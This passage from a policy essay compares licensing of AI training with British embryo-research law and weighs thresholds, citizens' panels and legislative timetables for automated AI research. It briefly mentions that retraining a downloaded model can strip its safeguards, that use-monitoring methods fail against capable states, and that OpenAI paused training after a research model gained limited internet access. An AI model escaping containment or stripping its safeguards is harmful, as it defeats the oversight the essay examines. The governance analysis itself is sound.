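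In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the confidential version. There it put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

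METR then spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as roughly twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Figures this uncertain could not safely support a conviction under a statute that made it a crime to go beyond a doubling.

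But the embryo limit was also a substitute for something harder to observe. Warnock's committee cared about the primitive streak, and the 1990 Act treats the streak as having appeared by day 14. An AI law could similarly use compute to decide who has to apply for a licence, and leave the judgement about capability to a committee that has seen the test results. The California report accepts that any useful threshold is a compromise between what matters and what is measurable, and Ansari also considers compute useful as a first screen. However, embryos develop at the same speed as they did in 1990, while the relation between compute and capability changes every year. Parliament could therefore write 14 days into an Act and leave it unchanged, but it would have to let ministers change a compute threshold by regulations.

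### A few large sites

Training frontier models is currently concentrated enough to license. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. A company may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, which is hard to do in secret.

Scientists can destroy an embryo completely at 14 days, but when a company deletes an AI model, nobody can be certain that every copy is gone. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a trained model needs only a few chips to run. Barnett thinks rival states could probably never verify a deletion to each other's satisfaction.

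Licensing would therefore have to begin before training. Embryo law is a good guide here because the HFEA approves each project in advance. Licensing would be less effective if smugglers hid enough chips, or if engineers learned to train dangerous models across many small sites. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to AI development, but the case for licensing before training doesn't depend on wanting a halt.

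Regulators would find it harder to control how people use a model once it exists. Ansari assessed twenty methods for doing this, such as monitoring requests or verifying which model a provider is running. Fifteen already have some commercial technology to support them, but none would be adequate against a capable state that ran the model itself. Anyone who can retrain a downloaded model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Licences for using models would mostly bind companies that intended to obey the law. Licences for embryo research have the same limitation, but a single scientist who broke the 14-day rule could do far less damage than someone who misused a model.

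### Owners and rivals abroad

Embryo researchers mostly worked in universities and hospitals. They needed public money and public trust, and after the Commons vote of 1985 they also feared a ban, so they campaigned for a regulator. The leading AI developers are private companies with large investments to recover. Some of their leaders also ask for regulation, but the companies can raise money without persuading a research council that the public approves.

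Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. Parliament's embryo rules kept prohibited work out of Britain even if a British scientist moved to a country with looser rules. But a dangerous AI system trained abroad could still harm people in Britain, so a national ban might fail even if every British company obeyed it.

Chinese AI companies are also close behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026. The first American model to score higher had come out in March. The margins of error are wide, but the scores suggest an American lead of months, which would disappear if American companies stopped training for a year and Chinese ones did not.

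A country without leading developers can still set conditions for companies that want to sell there, which is why foreign drug companies submit their medicines to the British regulator. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) compares AI with medicines, finance and climate policy, and finds that complexity, opacity and rapid change are not unique to AI. Its argument works well for the release and use of models, but is of little help with a system that a company in California trains and uses only in its own offices. The American government could regulate that system, but Barnett argues that no state will hold back for long unless it can verify that its rivals are doing the same.

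### Disputes about facts

Warnock's committee could get a description of a day-15 embryo that both supporters and opponents of embryo research accepted, even though they disagreed about what it meant. With advanced AI, experts also disagree about the facts. METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, even with access to the same confidential documents.

A citizens' panel can't settle a dispute about how dangerous an AI system is by discussing it. Two members might share the same values, but if one thinks the system has a one in five chance of causing a disaster and the other thinks the chance is one in a million, they will want opposite rules. Compromise is also harder. The 14-day rule gave something to people who thought that an embryo gains moral status gradually, but a dangerous AI system is no safer because experts disagree about it.

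Citizens can decide who should bear the burden of proof. A company might have to show that a system is controllable before training it, or a regulator might have to show that it is dangerous before stopping the work. The choice depends largely on how to weigh a lost benefit against a possible disaster, and experts have no special authority on that question. Parliament made a similar choice about mitochondrial donation when it accepted a lack of evidence of danger instead of requiring proof of safety. An AI panel should also say what new evidence would change its answer, because one side may turn out to be wrong on a factual question.

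### Harm beyond the person who consents

Medical ethics relies heavily on consent, such as an egg donor's signed form or a patient's right to refuse treatment. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* that the risk levels in laws such as the AI Act borrow heavily from the rules for research on human subjects, which focused more on harm to individuals than on harm to societies. They compare AI with coal, which injured miners but also warmed the climate for everyone. Although a miner could in principle refuse the job, nobody could opt out of the warming.

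Consent forms cannot cover people who never use an AI system but could still be harmed by it. This weakens the analogy with medicine but strengthens the case for consulting the public, because a vote after national debate is the closest a whole population can come to giving consent. Britain needed such a debate less urgently for embryos, because the research put hardly anyone outside the laboratory at risk.

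The harm may also be permanent. Barnett classes the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. His definition of such models is very broad and includes those that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. Not everyone will accept that this makes a model catastrophically dangerous, but the point about copies applies to any model that people later regret making.

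Mitochondrial donation also involves a change that nobody can undo, and requiring permission in stages suits such risks much better than relying on lawsuits afterwards. The HFEA approved patients one at a time, so a bad result could have stopped the programme while it was small. AI training can't be divided up by patient, but a regulator could make a company stop for tests at set points during training, and again before staff use the model for research.

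### Medicine's duties and institutions

The best-known case against copying medical ethics is Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Mittelstadt noted that at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, which had largely converged on something like the four principles of medical ethics. He argued that medicine could use such principles because it had four things that AI development lacks.

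Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company owes its main duty to its shareholders, and the people affected by its product may not be its customers. Medicine also has a long professional history in which disasters led to more precise rules, as when the Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi experiments and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams, and may never see the people they harm.

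Mittelstadt's other two points concern institutions. Medicine has ethics committees, professional boards and other bodies that decide what a principle like "beneficence" requires in a particular case. A negligent doctor can also lose the right to practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working. A study Mittelstadt cites found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on engineers' everyday decisions.

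He also warned that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" can hide disagreement, because people accept the same word but mean different things by it. This is a strong objection to the American bill of 2026, under which a commission would draw up non-binding principles on human dignity.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes creating the missing duty by designing chatbots as fiduciaries, with the loyalty that doctors owe to patients and lawyers to clients. This makes sense for someone asking a chatbot about an illness or a pension. It helps much less with a system that does AI research, because that system's client is the company that built it, and even perfect loyalty to the company would not protect anyone else.

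Smakman and Davies reply more generally that banks and drug companies also have shareholders, and that governments regulated both industries without waiting for them to develop professional ethics like those of doctors. They argue that voluntary schemes are "no substitute for robust public oversight" by regulators that can enforce their decisions. They also warn that telling a regulator to promote innovation or competitiveness can undermine its work on safety. This is a problem for anyone who promotes an AI commission as good for growth.

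Even without a law, principles may do some good by changing what engineers think their job includes, just as doctors who believe in a patient's right to choose will explain more than the consent form requires. But a company can hardly rely on this when deadlines or competition pressure its staff to do less.

Mittelstadt himself wanted governments to license the developers of high-risk systems, so his argument is compatible with the British embryo law. A named person at each clinic answers for its work and the clinic can lose its licence, so the HFEA does not depend on scientists being virtuous. Parliament could impose the same duty on an AI company, but it could not create the professional expertise behind that duty so quickly. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and a royal college could set up a credible licensing body together, but AI has no professional bodies with comparable standing.

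### May a company train a system to automate AI research?

Whether to let AI systems build their own successors is a good test of the procedure because the companies themselves are worried about it. Anthropic has described a future in which AI systems do this and only the supply of computing power limits progress. In a report quoted by The Decoder, the company wrote that whether anyone could keep such systems aligned with human intentions is "something we are least certain about". Anthropic also thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Supporters of going ahead reply that automated research could speed up medicine and work on AI safety, and that a less careful rival may go ahead anyway.

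A government that began the process in January 2027 would need to word the mandate carefully, because a company could avoid a ban on systems "meant to" automate research by calling its system a programming assistant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. Any model that writes good code can already do much of the engineering, so it would be better to ask when a company may let AI choose and run the experiments that lead to its next model. Ministers could leave AI's effects on jobs and schools to other inquiries, as they kept abortion out of the Warnock inquiry.

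A panel of perhaps a hundred people, selected by lot, would then hear from developers, critics and independent testers. It would soon find that little of the evidence is public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the testers disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing the details could speed up the race that worried the panel. The panel would need investigators with a legal right to see everything, who could report their conclusions without revealing the methods.

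If a majority recommended allowing the work under licence and a minority published its reasons for wanting a ban, the report would still need a condition that an inspector could check. For example, the condition could require a named employee to approve every training run above a certain size and record which experiments an AI proposed. This would be much easier to enforce than "keep humans in control", which is too vague. An inspector could read the records but couldn't tell whether the employee had thought before signing.

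The government would accept the report or give reasons for rejecting it. A statute would then make it an offence to work without a licence and let ministers adjust the size of training run that needs one. A regulator would take applications, send inspectors and stop work that broke the conditions. Britain's AI Security Institute could supply some of the expertise, but it tests models by voluntary agreement and would need legal powers.

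The table applies the intervals from the French revision (2018–2021) and the British process (1982–1991) to this case.

| Stage | French timetable | British timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Advisory body's report | September 2027 | January 2029 |
| Government's reply | July 2028, as a bill | May 2032, as a white paper |
| Statute | August 2030 | May 2035 |
| Regulator starts licensing | France already had an agency | February 2036 |

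The French route took about 42 months from mandate to statute and the British one about 100. The CCNE delivered its opinion after eight months and Warnock's committee its report after two years, so ministers and parliaments accounted for at least three-quarters of the time in both countries. Shortening the deliberation would therefore save less time than speeding up the later stages, and it would damage the part of the process that gives the law its claim to public support.

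### What AI could do by then

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score would rise by 49 points over the French timetable and about 117 over the British one. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The French process would last about as long as it took to get from GPT-4 to Fable 5.2.

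The subject of the example is changing even faster. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI R&D work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company put the figure at under 1 per cent in February. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, and according to Lorica it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year. A panel that opened in January 2027 would be asking whether to permit something already well under way.

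These figures don't show that a law passed in 2030 would be useless. The index doesn't measure danger, and a regulator could not infer from a further 49-point rise whether a system could run a laboratory by itself. The trend is also only about two years old, and before it the frontier for models that did not reason at length rose by 6 points a year. Anthropic's 26 per cent comes from ratings by its own models and describes work under human supervision, so it is a poor basis for predicting when the figure might reach 100 per cent.

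Rules differ in how quickly they go out of date. A list of forbidden AI abilities written in 2027 might be obsolete by 2030. A requirement that a named person approve each large training run would still make sense with a far more capable model, although that person would find it harder to understand what they were approving. The 14-day rule survived major advances in biology because it did not depend on which experiments scientists wanted to do.

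### Action within days

Governments and companies can act much faster than either timetable suggests. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this and other interventions as licensing in practice, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

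OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Both cases are evidence against the claim that nobody can stop frontier AI. The American government removed two leading models from use, and OpenAI paused its own most valuable work. Neither gave the public any part in the decision. An embryo researcher can read the conditions for a licence before applying, but a company facing an improvised use of export controls has to guess what the government will accept next time. OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when to resume.

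Emergency powers and consultations also serve different purposes. Eleven or 19 days is long enough to fix a security fault or negotiate with an official, but far too short to find out what the public thinks about automated research. Britain combined the two in 2001, when Parliament hurriedly banned placing a cloned embryo in a woman while the wider argument about cloning continued. An AI law could likewise let a regulator order a short halt, with published reasons and a right of appeal, while a panel considered the permanent rule.

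### Remedies for delay

Interim licensing is the remedy with the best record. British scientists ran a voluntary scheme from 1985 until the HFEA took over, and it gave Parliament a working model to copy. AI companies could start one now by agreeing not to begin certain training runs without approval from an outside body with lay members. METR's reviews are a beginning, but METR can't refuse permission, and it worked under an agreement that let Anthropic redact non-public information. The British scheme also had the threat of a ban behind it, and without a similar threat, a company that disliked a refusal could leave.

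A standing panel would save the months organisers spend recruiting and teaching participants. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three model constitutions from a pool submitted by companies, researchers and public petitions. Companies would have to train models on one of the three to win federal contracts that require it. The choices would stand for two years, but the government's AI testing centre could recall the council early if models changed too much.

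The early recall is the most useful part of this proposal, because two years of progress amounts to 28 points on Epoch AI's index. The proposal's weakness is that experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, so the companies would help teach the people judging their documents. The council also could not use procurement to influence a system that a company never sells. To deal with automated research, a standing panel would need a wider mandate than Frazier gives it and a licensing body to act on its advice.

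Deadlines for answering recommendations would help most where governments are slowest. The American law of 1974 gave the health secretary about eight months. British ministers took 40 months to respond to the Warnock report with a white paper, so the same deadline would have saved more than two and a half years. In France it would have saved about two months. But a deadline can't ensure that parliament passes the bill, and a minister in a hurry may find it easier to reject a recommendation.

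A government could also suspend the largest training runs until the panel reported, as Congress did with most federal funding for fetal research. Everyone who wanted to resume training would then want a quick report. But if the suspension lasted eight months, as the CCNE's work did in 2018, American companies could lose their whole lead over Moonshot. The suspension would be much easier to defend if rival countries had also agreed to wait.

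Expiry dates need more care, because somebody benefits when a rule lapses. A company can wait out a ban that expires. If a permission expires and nobody is available to renew it, the work stops by default, as federally funded IVF research did in the United States after 1980. The HFEA's research licences last at most three years, which would be far too long for AI. A six-month licence would suit AI better, provided the regulator had enough staff to decide on renewals in time.

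An expiry date on a licence also does nothing about a training run that has already finished, because the company still has the model and knows how to build another. The date would have to apply to continued use of the model for research, and the regulator would need access to the company's computers to check that this use had stopped.
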